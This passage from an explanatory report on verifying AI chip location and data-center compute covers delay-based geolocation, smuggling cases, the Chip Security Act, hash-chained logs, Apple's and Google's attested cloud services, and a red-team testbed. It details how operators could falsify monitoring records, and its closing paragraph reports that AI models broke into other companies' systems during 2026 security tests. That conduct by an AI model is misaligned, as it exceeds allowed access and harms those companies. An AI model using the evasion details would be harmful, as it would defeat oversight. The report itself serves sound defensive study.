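In all of these experiments, the researchers who developed a method also chose the attacks against it. Amodo's *Verification SitRep* grades the maturity of different parts of the field. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the SitRep places *adversarial validation*, testing by people trying to defeat the system, among the least developed. Amodo's own work on memory wipes shows the need for such testing. The first version of its results left out part of the security requirement, so the calculated wipe times were wrong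 and Amodo had to publish a correction.

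## Checking where chips are: measurements, diversion cases and laws

Whether a chip is in the right country is a much simpler question than what it has computed, and the evidence is more varied. It includes designs, laboratory tests, measurements over the public internet, criminal cases against alleged smugglers, and a US bill that may soon make some form of location check compulsory. In the running example, the US government allowed the accelerators to be exported on conditions. If one condition is that the chips stay in the operator's data center, the government would like to confirm this without sending an inspector every month.

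### How a delay limits the distance

GPS suits this task poorly. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and an attacker can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the US Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed measuring delays instead, which is less precise but harder to fake. The check works as follows:

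1. A *landmark*, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate.
4. The verifier converts the time into a distance that the chip can't exceed.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

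*maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a landmark (a server at a known location) to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark at the vacuum speed and about 1,000 kilometers at the fiber speed. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because that round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even in a vacuum. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

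The 1,000-kilometer figure assumes that the signal went through ordinary fiber. Microwave links through the air are almost as fast as light in a vacuum, and a state could build one. A verifier that needs proof should therefore use the larger circle.

An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply or sending it by a detour. It can't make the chip look nearer, because the reply can't travel faster than light and can't be prepared before the random number arrives. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in the licensed building with a bad connection looks the same as a chip in China.

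Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an operator could also use private high-speed cables to shorten delays and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The rule still holds, because this works only against a verifier that assumes ordinary internet detours. Suppose the verifier has learned from experience that 20 milliseconds usually means 1,000 kilometers. A direct private cable could carry a reply from 2,000 kilometers away in the same time. This wouldn't mislead a verifier that uses the physical limit, because its circle would already have a radius of at least 2,000 kilometers.

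The landmarks must be trustworthy, since an attacker who controls one can report any delay. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a general internet location service, uses calculations designed to tolerate some falsified measurements.

### Locating the key and locating the chip

The test only locates the signing key. If the operator could copy the key out of an accelerator, it could move the accelerator abroad and leave a small computer with the key in the licensed building. The small computer would pass every test. The key must therefore be impossible, or at least very expensive, to extract from the chip.

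Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, doubt that current chips meet this condition, because Nvidia's confidential computing excludes most physical attacks from its threat model. They suggest that an attacker could extract keys with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, and that this may be practical for a smuggler with only a few hundred chips.

One proposed alternative is to identify the chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Different parts of the accelerator race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. Before the sale, someone records each chip's results for many random seeds. Later, a landmark sends the chip one of those seeds that it has never used before and compares the answer with the recorded result.

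Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 accelerators, running each of two seeds ten times per accelerator, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right accelerator 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs produced no errors. But 24 accelerators is a small sample compared with the several thousand in the running example, and Tee and Happel have not shown that the fingerprints survive transport, aging or changes in temperature.

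A bigger problem is that an operator could hide a chip's move by running the program faster. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 percent speedup would save 29 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fiber, that is enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometers, farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize that optimizing the program or overclocking the chip could make this possible. The program would have to take far less time to run, or be much harder to speed up, before it could replace the key.

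### Measured accuracy

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed field measurements. Alpay and Alpay rented accelerators from cloud companies and checked their advertised locations. For two of the tests, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. They also tested whether the data would rule out 11 false locations.

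| Test | Landmarks used | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Alpay, machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | Right continent only; smallest circle 3,168 km in radius | 9 of 11 |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| *BFT-PoLoc*, internet addresses | Network with worldwide coverage | Within 100 km over much of the area | Not applicable |
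| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's own servers | Country | No published figure found |

The accuracy depended mainly on how close the nearest probe was. A probe near the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometers of it, while the nearest usable probe to the V100 could only place that machine within 298 kilometers. Both distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, and would be 50% larger at the speed of light in a vacuum. In the B200 test, Alpay and Alpay discarded a 169th probe that reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place.

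These were single runs on machines whose owners had no known reason to cheat. In the B200 test, the timed replies came from a network port on the server, while a separate program fingerprinted the accelerator. A dishonest provider could perhaps have put a small computer at the claimed site to answer the network test and kept the accelerator elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this, but it could do so only if the accelerator itself produced the timed reply.

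The accuracy a verifier needs depends on the distance to the nearest border, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also points out. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a location estimate with an error of 44 kilometers would show that a chip was in Hanoi rather than in China, but one with an error of 270 kilometers would not.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that estimates where chips are from communication delays between them and Nvidia's servers, in December 2025. Wccftech reports that it indicates the country. Using the tool was voluntary at first, which Tom's Hardware noted would limit its value against smugglers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI-focused cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces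 lawmakers*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, about 2.5 percent of the roughly four million it shipped in 2023 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for providers that refuse.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the highest figure is about $3 for each accelerator Nvidia shipped in 2023.

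### How chips have reached China

Most known diversion happens before chips reach their intended data center. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000.

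The US criminal cases fit this pattern, although they are still allegations. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional committee's account of two of them. A November 2025 indictment concerned chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. $300 million would buy 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

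The March charges appear to be the same case as an indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, against three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. After the real servers had gone to China, the smugglers allegedly set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the labels could have counted every server as present. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use serial numbers for a first screening and then request a signed reply from a powered-on chip, which a replica couldn't give.

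In another case, Bloomberg reported that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were in a Shanghai data center, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that, as far as he knows, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. But The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) quotes a congressman who says Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which he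 had previously denied.

None of these accounts mentions a location test. It would not have located the chips in transit, because a chip in a crate has no power and can't reply. But if chips had to report by a deadline, a missing reply could be useful evidence. Suppose a license covers 4,000 accelerators and requires each one to report from the data center within 90 days. If only 3,600 do, the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can ask about the other 400 by serial number. Some may be faulty or still in a warehouse. If smugglers took the rest, those chips are probably already in China and the shell company may be gone, but BIS can at least refuse the next license.

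The scale of smuggling is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled in 2024. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has. The two disagree partly about what to compare the number with. If the estimate is right, the smuggled chips equal about 3.5 percent of what Nvidia shipped in 2023, but 70 percent of the 200,000 AI chips a year that the center says Huawei can make. C4ADS (2026) mapped active smuggling routes and found that restricted chips also reach China through purchases by universities.

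### Inspections and returned chips

Physical checks can catch some of what delay measurements miss. BIS could ask an operator to send particular accelerators to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to bring them back from another country unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a small burden because data centers already replace faulty accelerators. In one fleet of 1,056 accelerators, the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. If 5 percent of the 4,000 accelerators were missing, 60 random requests would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing accelerator, by the sampling formula used earlier for computing records. Embassy staff would need training to spot a serial number moved from one chip to another.

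Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but AI can now generate fake live video of a server hall. An inspector can make this harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as opening a particular rack. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found delay-based checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends combining them with a small number of inspections. This seems right, since delay-based checks can cover every connected chip, and inspectors can then visit the sites where replies are slow or missing.

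### The Chip Security Act and the defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The rule would therefore cover chips already abroad only if they were re-exported or transferred. Exporters would also have to report diversion and tampering to BIS, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

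The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include it in the final version. As of December 4, negotiators had not released that version and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

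The strength of the location evidence depends on which methods the final text accepts. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and Infobae reports that companies could use delay-based signals, site inspections or sworn statements. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds is hard to forge. A sworn statement is only the operator's claim, backed by the threat of a penalty, and a foreign operator that is helping a smuggler may not fear a US penalty very much.

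The same package includes two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to US chips through data centers abroad. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment from allied countries. A separate bill that the Senate has already passed would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers may be especially useful against diversion in transit, when the chips send no signals.

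### Conditions on exports to the Gulf

The US government has set conditions for particular chip buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to a law firm's overview on Mondaq, the May 2025 agreements included strict security and reporting requirements for selected end users. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, again on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

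The detailed terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they include a location test. The nearest public model is a US program for approved foreign data centers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these data centers must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The operator writes the logs, so they have the same weakness as the records in most security standards. Because G42 and Core42 currently need no license, any conditions on their purchases must come from the rule that exempts them or from the agreement between the governments.

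The UAE is more than 2,000 kilometers from China, so a chip that replied to a landmark in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds could not be in China, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip could still be in Iran, just across the Gulf.

### Easier exports or a back door

Supporters of location checks expect them to make exports easier. If the US government could confirm that chips stay where their owners say, it would have less reason to refuse sales to countries that smugglers use. Cotton made this argument when he introduced the bill, which would require the Commerce Department to recommend each year for three years how to make export controls more flexible. The US think tank CNAS (2025) also wants software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. IFP, another US think tank, argues that more ambitious hardware could allow broad exports with precise limits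 on how buyers use the chips.

So far, events have not supported this hope. The US government tightened its rules for Southeast Asia in November 2026, two weeks before Nvidia announced its new tracking requirement. Location data could make later exceptions easier to justify, but the department does not have to follow a recommendation, and exporters have no guarantee of getting them.

Chip makers have objected mainly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.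 The method is still largely untested against operators who try to cheat.

China's objection is about who controls the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US proposals for tracking chips and claims that Nvidia could shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches. It later described Fleet Intelligence as a read-only service that cannot change how a chip works. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia plans to publish the source code of the program customers install.

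The two sides are partly arguing about different functions, locating a chip and disabling it. A chip can show that it is nearby by signing a random number, but this doesn't give anyone the power to switch it off. The Center for AI Safety also points out that the bill forbids back doors of the kind found in the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that let the US government read protected messages. Infobae notes that the bill would reveal diverted chips but not disable them.

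However, China has some reason to be suspicious. Foster has announced a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, and flexHEG's designers want chips that disable themselves after tampering. Chinese engineers cannot audit an Nvidia chip, just as the rival government in the running example cannot, and the published source code would not cover the firmware beneath it. Each government could run its own landmarks for a location test, so neither would have to trust the other's clock, but both would still depend on the chip maker's keys.

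### What a correct location leaves open

A location check can confirm where a chip is but not who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of buying chips. The chips in those data centers would pass a location check while doing work that the export rules are meant to prevent.

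US policy has therefore begun to cover who uses chips as well as where they are. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, since November 19, 2026, certain shipments to data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China have required a license. An operator may also need a license to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Enforcing these rules requires identifying the customers and their owners. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter identity checks and audits of how much computing each customer receives. These depend on company registers and the operator's billing records, which are much easier to falsify than location measurements based on the speed of light.

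Even honest customer records would not show what the work was for. A hospital group's account could pay for medical summaries or for training a model that an agreement forbids. A perfect location record would show the rival government that all the operator's accelerators were in the hall last March, but not what they were computing.

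## Monitoring in operating data centers: services and pilots

Nobody can find out later what a data center's accelerators computed unless someone recorded it at the time. Most data center operators record a great deal because they want to notice faults and intruders. Sensors and programs report events such as an opened door, a restarted server or a wrong password. A collector timestamps and stores the reports. Software compares them with fixed rules or the usual pattern and alerts staff, who investigate and may stop a machine.

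In the running example, the foreign operator owns this whole chain. It can switch off a sensor, set back a clock, delete entries or ignore an alarm. The model owner or the rival government could rely on the monitoring only if the records left the operator's control soon after each event, some of the sensors belonged to someone else, and alarms reached an outsider. When a sensor stops reporting, an operator that trusts its staff can treat the gap in the records as a fault to repair, but a verifier has to consider that someone may have caused it on purpose.

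In its call for information, the UK government asked which data are useful for monitoring whole AI systems and which are feasible to collect at scale, so it treated both questions as open.

### Signals at each layer

The table lists the main signals in the running example, who could falsify each one, and which other signal would contradict the false record.

| Signal | Who could falsify it | What would expose this |
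|---|---|---|
| Door and camera records | Operator's guards and the administrators of the entry system | Server logs, if a machine loses power while the hall is supposedly empty |
| Power draw | Operator, which runs the controllers that report each server's readings | The utility company's meter for the whole site |
| Firmware measurements | The chip maker, or anyone who has extracted a signing key | Door and camera records, if someone had to open a server to get the key |
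| Internal traffic | Operator, which configures the switches | The electric current of the accelerators, which fluctuates differently during training |
| Outgoing traffic | Operator, by leaving a cable out of the records | The telecom carrier's own traffic counts |
| Job schedule | Operator's administrators, or a model owner that mislabels a job | Power draw and internal traffic |
| Gateway requests | Whoever runs the gateway | Tenants' own counts of what they sent |

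Suppose the operator trains a forbidden model every night on 400 of its 4,000 accelerators, and enters the job in the schedule as answering questions for the bank. The gateway records show few requests at that hour, so the operator invents some. The bank's own count would then contradict the gateway records, if the bank compared the two. The internal network records show the large, regular data exchanges typical of training, so the operator has to edit those as well, and then adjust the power readings to match.

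This is a lot of work for a single dishonest administrator, but an operator that controls all the records can write a consistent set. A cross-check therefore helps only if different parties keep the two records. In the example, the utility company, the carrier and the tenants each keep a record that the operator cannot edit. But the utility company and the carrier are probably local, so the host government could order them to cooperate. A meter for the whole site would also miss small jobs.

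Door and camera records matter for the strongest attacks on attestation, which require someone to install a device at the server. Their value depends on the list of people with access. Apple, for example, rents space for some of its AI servers in other companies' data centers. According to its published audit report for the year to April 2026, it expects those companies to approve each person's access, withdraw it within 24 hours of closing that person's staff record, and review the list every quarter.

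### Logs that reveal later edits

A *hash-chained log* makes it harder to change records afterwards. Each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint covers both that fingerprint and the entry's content, much as in measured boot. Here is a log with three entries, using invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
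|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, technician 17 enters the hall | none | 4f2 |
| 2 | 02:14, server 212 loses power | 4f2 | a91 |
| 3 | 02:31, technician 17 leaves the hall | a91 | 0c7 |

If someone later changes "technician 17" to "technician 23" in the first entry, its fingerprint changes too, for instance to d38. The second entry still contains the old fingerprint, 4f2, so the fingerprints no longer match.

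However, the operator can repair the chain by putting d38 into the second entry, computing a new fingerprint for that entry, and doing the same for the third. The log is then valid again but ends in, say, 6be instead of 0c7. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, and only someone who already holds a copy of 0c7 would notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), whose software keeps such a log, states that the chain does not detect a rewrite by whoever controls both the log and the program that checks it.

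The operator could also simply delete the third entry, since the first two still form a valid log. The outside party therefore needs the number of entries as well as the latest fingerprint. *Accountability of Things* (2023), which reviews logging schemes for smart devices, notes that such logs are secure only up to the last point the device committed to a trusted party. If the operator sends a fingerprint every hour, it has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. Sending one every minute would cut that to a minute, and a year of 32-byte fingerprints would take up only about 17 megabytes.

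A secret key can protect a log against intruders. In a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, which *EmLog* (2017) summarizes, the logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted verifier and derives a new key from it for each entry. An intruder who breaks in finds only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries. The scheme doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, which could have kept the starting key. CloudTrail, Amazon's log service for cloud customers, has a similar weakness. It issues fingerprints of its logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that customers have to trust Amazon for them, and they can't rely on that trust if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

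These methods are well tested. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), linked fingerprints began with Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, later applied append-only logs at internet scale. Certificate Transparency arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, the structure in ETSI's annex. To prove that an entry belongs to a log built as a simple chain, the operator has to send the fingerprints of all the entries before it. With a tree of a million entries, the operator has to send only about 20 fingerprints. The hospital could therefore check the entries about its own requests without seeing the bank's.

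The operator might still give the hospital one version of the log and the rival government another, so the holders of the fingerprints have to compare them. The chain also preserves only what the operator entered. If the operator falsely wrote "technician 23" in the first place, or never recorded that server 212 lost power, only a cross-check against another party's record could expose it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

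Some companies already run AI services that publish fingerprints of their own software, so that outsiders can check which programs handle their data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the best documented. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. The servers originally all used Apple's own chips, so Apple owned the model, made the chips and operated the servers, and it was the user who had reason for distrust.

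Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log containing the measurements of all software that runs on the servers. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove them undetected. Before a phone sends a request, it asks for attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple also publishes the software in compiled form within 90 days of logging it or when a relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A release logged on March 1 could therefore process requests until the end of May before outsiders were able to examine it.

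Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a free set of tools for Mac computers that lets researchers check that the log is consistent, download each release, start it in a virtual machine, send requests to demonstration models and modify the software to study it. A researcher used these tools to find a flaw that compromised the service's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). This is good evidence that publication works, because the researcher didn't need Apple's permission to look, but it also suggests that the guarantees had been weaker than Apple believed.

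*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the service from the user's side. It confirmed that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, but found that some of the servers' behavior differed from the documentation. Tokens that should have been valid for one request worked between two and five times. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. Skipping the check doesn't let anyone use the service without a valid token, but it shows that readers of the source code cannot assume every check in it is active. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and researchers cannot compile it to confirm that it produces the programs the servers run.

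Apple also commissions audits and publishes a report every quarter on the preceding 12 months. According to Apple, the audits cover how it prepares, verifies and protects the servers, but not the AI services that run on them. The report for the year to April 2026 found the controls effective, but the auditor did not examine physical security at the three companies that rent space to Apple. For that, Apple relies on its own yearly review of those companies' audit reports.

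### An approved program that keeps data

Publication and attestation also do not establish what an approved program does with the data. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrate this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a simplified imitation of Apple's service. They built two servers that process photographs and entered both programs in an approved log. One program keeps nothing after processing a photograph, while the other also computes and saves a *gradient*, the list of adjustments that a training step would make to a model.

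Both servers passed the same checks and returned exactly the same files for all 27 test photographs. Husain and Nguyen then reconstructed the input almost perfectly from the gradient that the second program had saved. That input was a thumbnail of the photograph, only 64 pixels wide and high, and the gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, as much as an uncompressed color image of that size stored as 32-bit numbers.

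The experiment is not evidence that Apple does this, and it assumes that whoever approves the programs is dishonest or careless. In the real service, researchers could examine the second program after it was published and might find the extra step, but they would be searching compiled software, possibly weeks after the program had processed the photographs. In the running example, the hospital would face the same problem with the model owner's software.

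### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, which brought it much closer to the running example. Apple controls the software, Google operates the machines, and Nvidia and Intel supply the chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple uses more than confidential computing to keep the operator out. It also counts all the software on the machines, from the firmware to the host's operating system, as part of the trusted computing base, and promises to publish all of it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose.

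Two further measures address attacks on the hardware. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google machines in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If the ledger records which components belong together, it could also help against forgers who use another computer's attestation report, as in TEE.fail.

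This is probably the most demanding arrangement a model owner has obtained from an operator so far. But Apple is an exceptionally large customer, and a smaller model owner might not persuade an operator to rebuild its host software. Google also has a reputation to protect, so the arrangement doesn't show how an operator would behave if a government ordered it to cheat. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer, so the June description is partly a plan.

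### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models for phone features. Google designs the AI chips and operates the data centers. At launch, Google promised in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) a public ledger with fingerprints of the programs that run on the servers, which it updates before those programs receive any requests. An outsider can tell from a fingerprint alone that a program has changed, but not what the change does. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of its software available in later releases.

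The security company NCC Group audited the service between April and September 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it, including time to write a public summary. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report 11 findings in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, three rated as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. One of the medium findings was that the timing of messages might reveal which user sent a request. Google replied that the large number of users makes this difficult.

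The auditors openly report that they had to take some things on trust. They lacked permission to look into Google's internal systems, so Google employees crashed the programs during a shared-screen session to show that no copy of the memory remained. The auditors also could not confirm that only the three programs they examined handle user data, and they only briefly reviewed the more than 370 connections to other Google services. At that time, only Google and auditors it had given internal access could verify whether parts of the system had been compromised.

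The audit did not cover the protected environments on AMD processors in which several of Google's servers run. These environments use SEV-SNP, the technology that the interposer attacks defeated, so the audit does not address the risk from those attacks.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has protected user data well against its own employees, but that outsiders could still get it if "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to allow it. One central system at Google determines which servers count as genuine, and the company could have it approve a modified server that copies user data. The auditors consider this unavoidable. Computing on encrypted data would remove the need for trust, but an AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks for which such methods now work.

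One protection does depend on other companies. Cloudflare and Fastly relay the requests and hide the users' internet addresses, so Google would need their help to find out who sent a particular request. The auditors think this would most likely happen through a court order. In the running example, the equivalent danger is an order from the host government. A relay would protect the hospital only if the company running it were in another country.

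Other companies are working on similar services. NCC Group's *Reports* lists a 2025 review of a WhatsApp service that summarizes messages, and Sun's *Private AI* presents a design by TikTok researchers. All of these services were built to assure users that nobody reads their data, not to show a foreign government what else the machines are doing. The rival government could not use them to learn what the machines did last March.

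### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing wants to test exactly this kind of claim. It is building a testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe, on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators each, while they continue their normal work. The system is supposed to check three claims, namely where the accelerators are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. It combines signals from several layers:

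1. A control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other components and signs the power readings.
2. The processors and accelerators attest which software and model they are running.
3. A programmable network card and a second device limit the traffic and commit to records about it, but don't keep its contents.
4. A separate computer inside the cluster, the Assurance Node, compares all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs.
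5. The node applies the agreed rules and issues a receipt that is linked to the previous one by a fingerprint.

Only the receipts need to leave the data center. Anyone cheating would have to make the power, traffic and attestation reports all agree with the declared job, which is much harder than forging any one of them. But the Assurance Node compares all three, so anyone who took it over could issue clean receipts for any job. The parties would have to trust that node or, as in Cankaya's design, install several.

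The institute also provides the red team, which writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid. The laboratory experiments on verification lacked this separation. Both sides agree before the tests how to publish the results, including failures. The attacks include false attestation reports, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Because the institute runs the cluster, its red team should also be able to attack as a dishonest operator could.

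Lucid has set targets for the 18-month project. The system should estimate the amount of computing from the power readings with an error of at most 10 percent, and detect both an unauthorized move of the accelerators and traffic above the approved limit. Lucid also intends to fix every serious vulnerability the team finds.

Even if Lucid meets the first target, the remaining 10 percent error becomes a problem in a large cluster. A cheat who could exploit all of it would hide the work of 1.6 accelerators in the 16-accelerator testbed, but 10,000 in a cluster of 100,000. At the speed in Gloria Z's example, 1.6 accelerators would take about 20 years to reach the strict treaty threshold of 10^24 operations, but 10,000 would take 28 hours.

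This is the worst case. If the errors on different servers were random and independent, they would largely cancel out, and the estimate for 12,500 servers would be off by only about 0.1 percent. A cheating operator would try to keep the errors from canceling out by choosing settings that make every server look less busy than it is. To be useful, the testbed's results would therefore need to include how far the red team could push the error in one direction, as well as the average error in normal use.

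Lucid describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators as an unsolved problem. Two of the hardest parts are the number of devices that have to sit in the path of the data and making sure that each is installed correctly. Lucid also cites Amodo's assessment that work on installing network taps, securing the computers that rerun jobs, and conducting physical audits is not on track.

### Visibility and confidentiality

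Anyone who can see enough to catch every misuse can usually also see things that tenants want to keep private. To protect users' privacy, Apple left general-purpose logging and remote administrator login out of its servers and allowed only predefined measurements to leave them. Investigators would therefore have little evidence to work with after a break-in. Full logs would give them more, but anyone who stole the logs would also get the users' prompts.

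The usual compromise is to release summaries, such as the number of requests per hour or the volume of outgoing traffic. Google wants its staff to see only anonymous statistics about the use of its service. Traffic totals might reveal a rapid theft of the weights to the model owner in the example, but a slow theft could stay below the threshold. Summaries can also reveal more than intended. Anderson and colleagues found that an observer could infer the length of requests to Google's service, and that the timing of a request can show when a user received an email or a call. A sudden rise in the hospital's requests at night could similarly reveal an emergency. An operator that calculates the summaries can also falsify them as easily as any other record.

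*Local checking* keeps the detailed records in the building and releases only the verdict. The Assurance Node works this way. Morrison (2025), in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, presented a commercial version from the startup EQTY Lab, in which hardware-backed certificates document each step of an AI process. In a demonstration with a medical imaging model, an auditor could verify the steps without seeing the model or the data. The company reports a computing overhead of 10 percent. Local checking allows much more precise questions than a summary does, because the checking device has access to all the records. However, the parties must agree on the questions in advance, and they must all trust the device.

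With *delayed disclosure*, the operator commits to a record immediately and hands it over later, as Apple does with its software. The delay gives a bad program time to do harm. Eventual disclosure may be acceptable for software, which loses much of its commercial value once a newer version replaces it. It works poorly for patient records, which may still be sensitive decades later, and for model weights, which remain valuable for as long as the model is competitive.

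In the running example, local checking seems best for the rival government's question, because the government needs to know exactly how large training runs are but has no legitimate need for the prompts. The model owner could receive traffic totals every minute, and the operator could publish its host software after a delay. The hospital would have to accept that its prompts pass through one more machine, the local checker, and would reasonably want a say in who builds the checker.

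## Incidents in which a supplier, operator or tenant could not be relied on

Monitoring is useful only if somebody notices a failure in time and acts on it. In 2026 several leading AI companies did not notice in time that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. They took between nine days and about three months to find out.

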